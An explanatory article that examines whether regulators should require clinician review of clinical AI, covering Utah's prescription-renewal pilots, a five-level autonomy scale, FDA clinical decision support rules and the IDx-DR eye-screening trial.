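# Should regulators write human-in-the-loop requirements into the rules for clinical AI?

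## Human oversight rules in medicine and the dispute over them

Human oversight rules in medicine are laws and professional policies that require a clinician to review an AI system's recommendation, or make the decision personally, before it affects a patient. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that US state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July. These figures cover all kinds of health AI bills, not only those about a doctor's review. Critics of the oversight rules say that a doctor's check may add little safety as software improves, and that regulators should test results instead. Defenders answer that the critics' evidence comes mostly from simulations, and that a licensed person must remain accountable.

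### One prescription, three arrangements

A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablets for two years needs a renewal when the prescription runs out. A pharmacist can dispense any refills left on an existing prescription, but a renewal is a new authorisation, and in the United States generally only a licensed prescriber can give one.

How much thought goes into renewing a prescription is in dispute. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) holds that every request calls for reassessing whether the dose is still right, whether the patient has developed side effects, whether a new medicine interacts with the old one, and whether the drug still works. Doctronic, a company that wants to automate renewals, claims in the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026)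 that clinicians often renew without contacting the patient or after a standard set of questions. Doctronic has an obvious interest in describing the work that way, but both accounts could be true of different doctors on different days. A rule that requires a doctor's approval ensures only as much checking as the doctor actually does.

To renew a prescription through Doctronic's software, the patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the old bottle. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and passes the case to a human clinician if the dose or schedule has changed. It then asks what the tablets are for and whether they work, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days.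 It is not allowed to start a new drug or alter the treatment plan.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the licensing board that in the opening phase of Utah's pilot, a physician reviews and approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. This puts a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect.

If that phase shows consistent safety, the physician reviews prescriptions soon after the software issues them. Later, the physician reads only a random sample, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* The patient may have taken the tablets before the review. This is a *human on the loop* arrangement, in which the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it, audits samples or takes over difficult cases.

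The software could also renew prescriptions without a doctor reviewing any cases before or afterwards, even as a sample. Utah has not agreed to this for Doctronic. When Tanner wrote in November 2026, the pilot was still in its opening phase, with a practitioner authorising every request.

*Autonomous clinical AI* means software that makes or carries out a clinical decision without a clinician first approving that individual case. The term applies whether clinicians audit the decisions afterward or no doctor is involved at all. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, the middle phase of the Utah pilot covers 1,000 patients, with a clinician reviewing every decision retrospectively. The software would still be autonomous in that phase, because its decisions would go to the pharmacy before a doctor reviewed them.

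*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) applies the same pair of loop terms to running computer systems. There, the software may decide alone only within limits that people have set in advance, and only when they can reverse the result. Medicine meets the second condition only in part, because a doctor can cancel a 90-day supply of the wrong tablet but cannot undo the doses a patient has already taken.

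### The scale from A0 to A4

The distinction between a human "in" the loop and "on" the loop is too coarse for much of what follows. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a gradient of five levels in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR). A system's level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case.

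- A0, informational support. The software finds or condenses information, for example by summarising a patient's record. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* treats summaries and record retrieval as low-risk work, since a doctor can readily check the output and it does not directly enable an action.
- A1, advisory decision support. The software recommends and the clinician acts. An algorithm that watches hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, might advise fluids and an antibiotic. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) recounts one clinician's worry about exactly this advice: it could kill a patient with kidney failure if the algorithm has no record of the kidneys.
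- A2, human-confirmed execution. The software prepares an order that is ready to go, and a person releases it. Doctronic's renewals in the opening phase belong here.
- A3, bounded delegated action. The software acts within set limits, and nobody authorises the individual case at the time. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits beforehand, according to an opinion article, Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.
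- A4, adaptive autonomous management. The software runs a course of treatment over time and adapts what it does. A hypothetical case would be a program that takes over a patient's blood pressure for a year, choosing drugs, changing doses and ordering blood tests as the home readings come in.

Liu and Liu distinguish levels A1, A2 and A3 by what the software prepares and whether a person must authorise it. At A2, the software starts to prepare things that a computer can execute, and they want explicit, informed authorisation for each case before anything is sent. At A3, there is no such authorisation. Most of the legal dispute is about the boundary between A2 and A3, because it separates a human in the loop from autonomous clinical AI.

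The lower line, between A1 and A2, also matters. At A1, a doctor who agrees with the software still has to write the order, while at A2 the doctor may only have to click once. Both could count as human review under the law. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also distinguishes drafting a set of orders from placing them. It warns against oversight that amounts to a nominal final check and proposes putting human review before the steps that are dangerous or hard to undo.

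The levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so a product can move up the scale without a change to its code. A Utah pilot run by Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne creams and gels, is designed to move up in this way. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out (A2). For the next 400, the software sends the prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly (A3). After that, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. This stage is still A3 despite having far less review, so the level alone does not indicate how closely physicians supervise the software.

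At A4 it becomes unclear what approving each output would mean, because the software takes a long series of small steps and each one changes the situation for the next. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* concedes that reviewing every small action may be impractical. It proposes that when mistakes become harder to correct, the software should automatically lose some of its permissions until a human has looked again.

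Liu and Liu hold that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task, so not every system should move up the scale. They also call for independent studies of whether different people would classify the same system the same way. Until someone does those studies, the levels are best treated as a shared vocabulary.

### Products and people

Two bodies of law apply to the blood-pressure prescription. *Device regulation* governs which medical products, including software, a company may sell and on what evidence. In the United States it is mostly federal, and the FDA applies it. *Professional-practice rules* are the licensing and scope-of-practice laws on who may diagnose, treat and prescribe. U.S. states write these laws, and state boards license and discipline practitioners. Europe has a similar division, in which the European Union sets product rules and each country handles medical licences.

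The division between regulating products and licensing people causes few problems with older equipment. A blood-pressure cuff is a product, and the doctor who reads it and writes the prescription is a person. Software that takes the reading and renews the prescription does some of the work of both. FDA clearance would cover the software's safety and performance for its intended use, but it would not license the software to prescribe under state law. Device regulators also expect a product not to change. James Hennessy, a health-care lawyer, told Managed Healthcare Executive that a self-updating system the FDA approves in January might operate quite differently by July.

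State boards have the opposite problem, because their methods presuppose a human being. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) observes that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. A company that runs the software can pay a fine or lose a permit, but no individual there made the decision about a particular patient's tablets.

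Such software is still subject to the law. Often both bodies of law apply, though neither fits well. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), an alert to telehealth companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, says they may have to follow federal device requirements and prescribing restrictions as well as state law. It also reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint in May 2026, which the firm describes as the first action of its kind by a state medical board.

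In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the company for these prescription renewals. It agreed to treat the software, for most purposes, as a telehealth provider, a category meant for people. It also agreed not to take action against a clinician whose only role is to be named as the official prescriber. But Utah could waive only its own rules, so Doctronic remains subject to federal law and must obtain any federal permit it needs.

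Ideas for reform have drawn on both device regulation and professional licensing. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices somewhat as examiners assess physicians, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would create a category called "Clinical AI Service", licensed by a state board, to keep professional services separate from commercial devices.

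### Mandates, outcomes and hard-coding

An *oversight mandate* legally requires a clinician to review or make decisions in which AI plays a part. An *outcome-based rule* sets the safety or performance that a provider must achieve and lets the provider decide how, including whether to use human review.

The difference is easier to see with taxis. A city could require a licensed human driver in every taxi, or it could require every taxi company to keep injuries below a certain number per million miles, with or without drivers. The driver requirement would ban a driverless fleet with a spotless record, while the injury limit would ban a fleet whose careless human drivers exceeded it. Hennessy, who lives in San Francisco, where robotaxis operate, points out that speed limits still apply to a car with no driver, and the injury limit does not settle who should get the ticket.

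For the blood-pressure tablets, a mandate would be something like "a physician shall approve each renewal". An outcome-based rule might cap the share of renewals that turn out to be harmful and require the company to collect the data through *postmarket monitoring*, which means checking a product's performance after it has gone into use. An inspector can check compliance with the mandate by seeing whether a doctor signed, but the outcome-based rule requires someone to decide how many harmful renewals in a thousand are too many. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked Tanner's readers whether 95 percent accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80, or 70, and said that nobody knows yet.

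*Hard-coding* means writing one oversight design into a statute or rule, so that only a new law or rulemaking can change it. A state can require a doctor's review without hard-coding it, as Utah did with Doctronic. The requirement to review every case is in a 12-month agreement that either the state's AI office or the company can end at any time, and the office can amend the agreement's safety protocol in writing. If the legislature had put the same requirement in a statute, moving from full review to sampling would have required a vote. Someone can therefore believe that a doctor should approve every renewal today and still oppose making that a statutory requirement.

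Legislators can also make permission for clinical AI hard to withdraw. Under the Cicero Institute's bill, the new board would need a two-thirds majority to restrict what a licensed AI may do.

### The main positions

Many doctors' organisations want to keep a physician in charge. "Physicians have to be in the loop," John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Axios in August 2026. AMA policy is that AI tools for work such as diagnosis and prescribing must be part of a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. On the scale above, this position allows A0 to A2 but nothing higher.

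Others think the law should let software do a task without a doctor once evidence shows that it can do so safely, with each task judged separately. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes a version in which the AI acts alone on cases that meet defined criteria and only supports the clinician on the rest. An essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 went much further and predicted that AI alone would probably outperform both doctors and doctors using AI at the cognitive parts of medicine. The AMA has moved some way in this direction. Its October 2026 framework, summarised in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, adopts the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". That principle is hard to reconcile fully with Whyte's remark two months earlier, though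 the framework is not binding.

A third group would allow autonomy only through staged supervision or a licence. Utah's pilots are the working example of the staged approach. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes a general scheme in which the software first flags problems, then makes recommendations once it has proved reliable, and acts directly only in narrow uses, after convincing evidence of safety and with continued supervision. Supporters of a licence would eventually allow more autonomy. The September 2026 version of the Cicero Institute's bill, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, would start a company on a two-year provisional licence and could extend to software that diagnoses and prescribes with no human supervising each case.

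## The US exemption for software a clinician can check

US federal device law already gives human review a legal role, though it does not mandate oversight. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some *clinical decision support* (software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care) from the definition of a medical device. A developer can sell software that is not a device without going to the FDA first. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must design the software so that a health professional can check the basis of its recommendations.

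### The four criteria

The exemption is one long sentence in the federal code, available on the government's publishing site, govinfo. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) splits it into four criteria, and a program must meet all four to be exempt. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

1. The developer does not intend the program to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable as an input. The stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern.
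2. The program displays, analyses or prints medical information. This can be about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, or general, such as clinical guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA counts nurses, pharmacists and other licensed practitioners as well as doctors.
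4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for developers to meet. The FDA recommends that they state who should use the program and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used. The program should also flag anything missing or odd in each patient's record.

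Two of the agency's examples differ mainly in what the developer discloses. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. It is exempt because the doctor can see the full study reports and which studies best match the patient. A second program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because its developer does not supply the full reports or identify the closest studies. The quality of the ranking does not affect either classification. In a third example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. This software is still a device because the doctor cannot tell which facts in the record led to the suggestion.

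The criterion also concerns what the developer intends and makes possible. Nobody has to show that doctors who use an exempt program read the studies behind it. The FDA says only that some developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

### What the FDA changed between 2022 and 2026

Congress has not changed the four criteria, but the FDA has changed how it reads them. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a consultancy's transcript, contains the stricter reading. Despite its title, it reproduces the agency's text of September 2022. Under that text, a program failed the third criterion if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. The FDA cited *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and argued that a doctor who sees a single answer may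 be more likely to accept it than one who has to choose. (A later section covers experiments that have since tested how often doctors catch such errors.) A program also failed if it gave a risk score or merely stated that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease.

Lawyers objected quickly. The law firm Sidley argued in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that padding a list with unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most probable. It also reported that the FDA had counted advice to "do nothing" as a specific recommendation in a webinar. The 2022 text also excluded software for time-critical decisions, and the National Law Review pointed out that the agency had not defined the term. Regulatory attorney Brad Thompson called that exclusion extra-statutory, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways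 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the senator who by then chaired the Senate's health committee among the critics.

The critics had a good argument about the third criterion, because Congress wrote "recommendations to a health care professional" and a single recommendation fits that wording. The FDA had a stronger case on the fourth, because a doctor who has thirty seconds to act cannot independently review much.

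The 2026 guidance indirectly allows some single answers. The FDA still holds that a specific output fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise meets the criteria, the agency will exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. A program may now recommend one particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, or predict a patient's risk of future heart trouble from smoking history, weight, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not specify in the guidance who decides that only one option is appropriate. In practice the developer will decide first, since the FDA does not review the product before sale.

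Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear why the FDA did not read the third criterion more broadly. They note that enforcement discretion lets the agency reverse its policy later. A developer who relies on the policy is therefore less secure than one whose program is exempt under the statute. The FDA also made these changes without asking for public comment first, which the two lawyers call unusual for revisions of this size.

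The changes helped time-critical software much less. The FDA removed urgency from its general discussion of the third criterion but kept it under the fourth, where it now also discusses automation bias. (The correction of 29 January deleted two leftover references.) An alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device, as is the heart-risk program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant falls under the lenient policy, but the guidance sets no cutoff between 24 hours and 90 days.

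The FDA also asks for less disclosure than it did in 2022, when it wanted a summary of the logic or methods. It now accepts a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and warns against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this on behalf of companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but it may leave the doctor with less to check.

### One drug warning, three legal answers

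Suppose the blood-pressure tablets from the earlier example are lisinopril, and a doctor is about to add spironolactone, which also lowers blood pressure. Both drugs can raise blood potassium, and together they can raise it enough to disturb the heartbeat. A program in the medical record detects the combination and warns the doctor.

The program meets the first criterion because it reads a list of medicines, not an image or signal. That list and the official drug labels are medical information, so it meets the second. It also meets the third, because the FDA includes drug-interaction warnings to clinicians among its examples. To meet the fourth, the warning should link to a current and trusted source, and the doctor needs time to read it before signing. The program is then exempt, and would still be exempt if it used the patient's last potassium result, because a single laboratory value counts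 as medical information.

If the same program sends the same warning to the patient's phone, it fails the third criterion, because a patient is not a health care professional. It fails even though it uses the same data and is just as likely to be right. The FDA holds that software making recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. The developer may still avoid the device requirements, since the agency has other policies under which it does not enforce them for some lower-risk software.

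In the last version, the program cancels the spironolactone itself and sends the change to the pharmacy. None of the FDA's examples covers this, but the program is a device under the criteria. It fails the third criterion because it replaces the professional's judgement, and the fourth because no professional reviews anything before the change takes effect.

A program that drafts the corrected prescription and waits for the doctor to click falls awkwardly in between. On the scale from A0 to A4, it is A2, human-confirmed execution. In 2022 the draft would have counted as a specific treatment output and made the program a device. Today a developer could argue that only one correction was clinically appropriate and claim enforcement discretion. However, several of the FDA's lenient examples describe outputs that a professional should have "reviewed, revised, and finalized", and it is unclear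 whether one click is enough.

### A condition with another way in

Review matters under the Cures Act only because a developer can avoid device regulation by designing software whose recommendations doctors can check. The Act does not require doctors to check them, so doctors who click past every warning may be practising bad medicine, but they have not broken this law.

A developer who wants no human in the loop can submit evidence to the FDA that the software is safe and effective for its intended use. The agency cleared UpDoc's insulin software this way, so device law regulates autonomous clinical AI but does not forbid it. State professional-practice rules may still block such software, and the exemption does not change those rules.

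The Act is therefore an odd precedent for both sides. Congress wrote human review into the statute, and only Congress can remove the four criteria. But those criteria define an exemption, and the FDA has since used nonbinding guidance to change which software qualifies in practice.

### Whether the exemption limits what developers build

Companies will tend to build designs that avoid regulation rather than ones that attract it. *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), a *JAMA Health Forum* article by Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, argues that this has already happened. He writes that many developers of electronic medical records deliberately left out analytical features that would have triggered "costly and uncertain regulation". Other companies sold those features to hospitals as separate plug-in devices. Gottlieb thinks this was tolerable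 for reading scans, but that the most valuable AI would draw on the whole record at once and is hard to sell as a separate module.

Gottlieb doesn't say how many features developers withheld, though as a former FDA commissioner he is well placed to hear about them. His fear that an AI function inside a record system could turn the entire system into a device looks exaggerated. Under the statute, when a product combines device and non-device functions, the FDA may not regulate the non-device part as a device. It may only consider how that part affects the device part's safety and effectiveness.

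Gottlieb was also writing against the 2022 guidance, and the 2026 version resolves part of his complaint. The rest stems from the statute. A program that combines hundreds of facts in a way nobody can follow will have trouble meeting the fourth criterion, however accurate it is. The FDA cannot waive that criterion, although it can choose not to enforce the requirements that apply to software that fails it. Gottlieb would let health record companies sell such tools without premarket review if the tools met FDA criteria for design and validation and did not make diagnoses or treatment decisions autonomously. The agency would then check real-world results. This is close to an outcome-based rule, but a clinician would still make the decision.

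The opposite worry is that the clinician's review is mostly a formality. A doctor can compare a recommended drug with a guideline, but she is much less likely to discover between appointments that the developer validated the program on patients unlike hers. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, still warn that software producing risk scores or likely diagnoses could endanger patients if developers have not validated it properly. The 2026 guidance allows more of this software onto the market without FDA review.

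A separate federal rule fills some of this gap, since it applies to exempt software as well as devices. It requires developers of certified health record systems to disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool, including its training data, external validation and maintenance schedule. Michael Craige, the founder of Precoh, explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that the disclosures mainly serve hospital buyers and quality committees, who have more time to compare products than a doctor with a patient in the room. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to drop the disclosures, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. It had not made a final decision when Craige wrote.

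Craige also reports that randomised trials supported fewer than 2 percent of the AI devices the FDA has cleared. He means this as a criticism of oversight in general, but it is also evidence against assuming that software is well tested once it counts as a device. Sending more programs to the FDA would bring more scrutiny, but often not a trial that shows whether patients do better.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can end the exemption for a particular software function after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have "serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must first publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment, and must consider whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the recommendation. This is a sensible test, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and makers of exempt software do not have to send the FDA the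 injury reports required of device makers.

On balance, the 2026 changes weaken Gottlieb's objection and strengthen the worry about nominal review. The FDA could address some of that worry without a new law by routinely expecting usability tests, including tests of whether doctors notice when the program is wrong.

### Chatbots that patients consult directly

A patient could instead ask a general-purpose chatbot whether lisinopril and spironolactone are safe together. The chatbot may escape device regulation even if its answer matches, word for word, the phone warning that counted as a device. Under the doctrine of *intended use*, a product is a device only if the company behind it intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and the company's claims and marketing are the main evidence of that intent. The FDA applies the same reasoning to activity monitors, which may measure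 the body without being medical devices if nobody intends or markets them for a medical purpose.

A company that offers a chatbot for drafting letters, writing code and answering questions on any subject can argue that it was the user who chose to use it for diagnosis. That argument would be much weaker if the company advertised the same model as a way to identify a rash. The FDA's decision-support guidance contains no chatbot example, so this is an inference from the doctrine, and the agency could take a different view.

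The FDA has tried a broader theory before. In a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wearable that estimates blood pressure, it said that such an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the company markets it for wellness. Under that theory, a chatbot that interprets laboratory results could also be treated as a medical device. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA's position was weak, and in January 2026 the agency revised its separate guidance on wellness products to allow such estimates for wellness uses. But the revised policy excludes products whose outputs prompt or guide specific clinical action, so a chatbot that tells someone to stop taking a tablet could not easily rely on it. Its developer would have to argue instead that the chatbot has no medical purpose.

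Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for the AI care company Counsel Health, complained in the Los Angeles Times that the most autonomous clinical AI is the least regulated. His complaint fits general-purpose chatbots better than products sold as medical, which the law regulates more strictly the more autonomous they are. He accepts that products sold as medical presumably remain under full FDA oversight.

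Many people are affected. La Opinión's *¿Qué me pasa?* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults use AI chatbots for at least one health-related reason, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what might be causing symptoms, 22% to ask about possible treatments, and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. Use is highest among people under 30, at 44%, and falls to 17% among those over 65. KFF, a health research organisation, asked different questions and found similar levels. Its *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and that a fifth of those users gave the cost or difficulty of getting care as a major reason. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information monthly, up from about 17% two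 years earlier.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) also reports that nearly all of the users in the Pew survey called the information at least somewhat helpful. This measures satisfaction, and people who received confident but wrong advice about their potassium might well have given the same answer.

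## The eye-screening device authorised to work without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a clinician reading the images. It could not use the decision-support exemption because it analyses medical images, so its developer, IDx, had to submit clinical trial results to the agency. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the software as LumineticsCore.

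### From the camera to the referral

In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year. Treatment works best early, but Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. Family doctors see these patients regularly but may not feel comfortable judging a retina.

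With IDx-DR, a staff member at the practice takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough and, if not, tells the operator what went wrong. After three failed attempts, it recommends drops to widen the pupil. A second algorithm looks for bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines what it finds into one result for the patient.

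Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* quotes the device's two possible results. A positive result reads "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional", and a negative result advises repeating the test in 12 months. An eye specialist examines patients with a positive result before any treatment starts, so a false alarm means an extra visit and some worry. A patient with a negative result may not have another eye test for a year. The family doctor passes on the result but usually cannot tell whether it is wrong.

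The scale from A0 to A4 grades software by the actions it takes, and IDx-DR is hard to place on it because it takes none. It is still autonomous clinical AI, since it makes a diagnosis that no clinician approves.

### The trial behind the decision

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision. IDx enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None of these people had eye symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who operated the camera had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training.

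At the same visit, a professional photographer took more thorough images with a different camera. These included stereo photographs of a much larger area of the retina and a cross-sectional scan of the macula, the part responsible for sharp central vision. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's result, and their majority grade was treated as correct. A patient was classed as having "more than mild" disease if either eye reached a set level on a standard research scale or had swelling of the macula.

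IDx set its targets in advance, after discussing them with the FDA. They were 85% for *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the test catches, and 82.5% for *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the test clears. The software caught 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. IDx had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. After a correction for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software produced a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the Wisconsin centre could grade.

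Sensitivity narrowly exceeded its 85% target. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The Wisconsin centre had no complete grading for 40 patients. Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the software had been wrong about all of them, which is an extreme assumption.

IDx did not compare the software with a doctor working alone or with a doctor using it. Abràmoff and colleagues, some of whom are on the maker's staff, cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking into the eye caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same research scale. Comparisons across studies are imprecise, but these figures are a reason not to assume that a specialist would have caught most of the cases the software missed.

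To see what the accuracy figures mean in practice, suppose a clinic gets usable results for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. This 20% prevalence is close to the 19% in the trial, excluding the extra high-risk patients. The clinic would have to test about 1,040 people to get 1,000 usable results. The second column shows the same calculation for a healthier group.

| | 200 of 1,000 have the disease | 50 of 1,000 have the disease |
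|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 174 | 44 |
| Cases missed | 26 | 6 |
| False alarms | 74 | 88 |
| Correctly cleared | 726 | 862 |
| Positive results that are right | 70% | 33% |

In the healthier group, two out of three referrals are unnecessary, even though the software is no less accurate. The software missed 25 people with the disease in the trial. Based on the photographs, only one of them had disease that threatened their sight, but adding the macular scans raised that to four.

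### What took the place of a reviewing doctor

The FDA accepted the missing reader because other limits narrowed what could go wrong.

- The patient must be at least 22, with a diagnosis of diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.
- The clinic must use one camera, the Topcon NW400.
- The maker must supply a training programme for operators and test whether it works.
- The software answers one question about one disease, and withholds an answer if the photographs are too poor.
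- A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist. A patient with no result has an immediate retest or also goes to a specialist.
- The algorithm does not learn from use, and a protocol lays down which changes require a new submission to the FDA.

Because its output is narrow, IDx-DR can give a negative result to a patient with signs of another eye disease. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. Those results were correct for the condition the software was built to detect, but an ophthalmologist examining the same eyes might have noticed the enlarged cup. The FDA addressed this with a warning that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma and that patients need a separate check.

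The decision also opened the way for competitors. IDx had used the *De Novo* route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a regulatory category, and later makers can get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent. The rival AEYE-DS received clearance this way in 2022. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022), its targets were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and it reached 93% and 91% in a study of 531 people. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), by the maker's staff and other researchers, has since reported three such studies covering more than 1,200 patients.

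The regulation requires makers to measure accuracy but sets no minimum. IDx chose a stricter target than AEYE for missed cases and a looser one for false alarms. This is close to an outcome-based rule, except that the makers and the agency set the required outcome for each product. The regulation also doesn't require a human reader, so there is no such requirement to repeal later.

### Who pays for mistakes, and who pays for the test

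A family doctor has reason to avoid a test that she cannot check but might be sued over. To address this, the device's maker accepted liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls innovative but exceptional. The AMA has likewise recommended that developers be liable for the errors of autonomous AI.

A contract between the maker and a clinic settles which of them bears the cost, but it does not bind the patient or a state medical board. A maker would have little reason to cover a clinic that ignored a positive result or tested someone outside the authorised group. The case therefore shows that a company can take financial responsibility for a diagnosis, but people who want a licensed person to be answerable are asking for more than that.

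American clinics could legally use IDx-DR before they had a dedicated code for billing it. They bill insurers with codes from Current Procedural Terminology, a list that the AMA maintains. In January 2021 the list gained code 92229, for retinal imaging that software analyses by itself. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, say that Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers reimburse such systems. Each insurer decides what to pay, so a code does not guarantee a good price.

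### Completed tests and specialists' time

An accurate test doesn't help patients who never have it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre. One group had the AI test during their visit, and the other got a referral to an eye specialist and education about why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group.

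The test took place while the patients were already there, which makes the 100% less surprising. The software flagged 25 of them, and 16 (64%) then went to a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare the 64% with the 22% in the control group, but a patient who has just heard that something is wrong has a stronger reason to go than one who only needs a check.

These patients were also too young for the FDA's authorisation. The device had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9% when checked against a retina specialist's review of the images, so about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. That is a good argument for taking the age limit seriously.

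A trial in Rwanda isolates the effect of speed better. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes how researchers randomised 275 patients flagged by AI to hear the result either at once or only after a human had graded the images. Of those told at once, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, against 39.6% of those who waited. Waiting for human review therefore reduced attendance, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

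The benefit can remain when humans are involved. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 meta-analysis, includes an American study in which IDx-DR assisted human graders. Within three months, 35.5% of patients screened this way attended a follow-up, compared with 12% of a comparison group. The American study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

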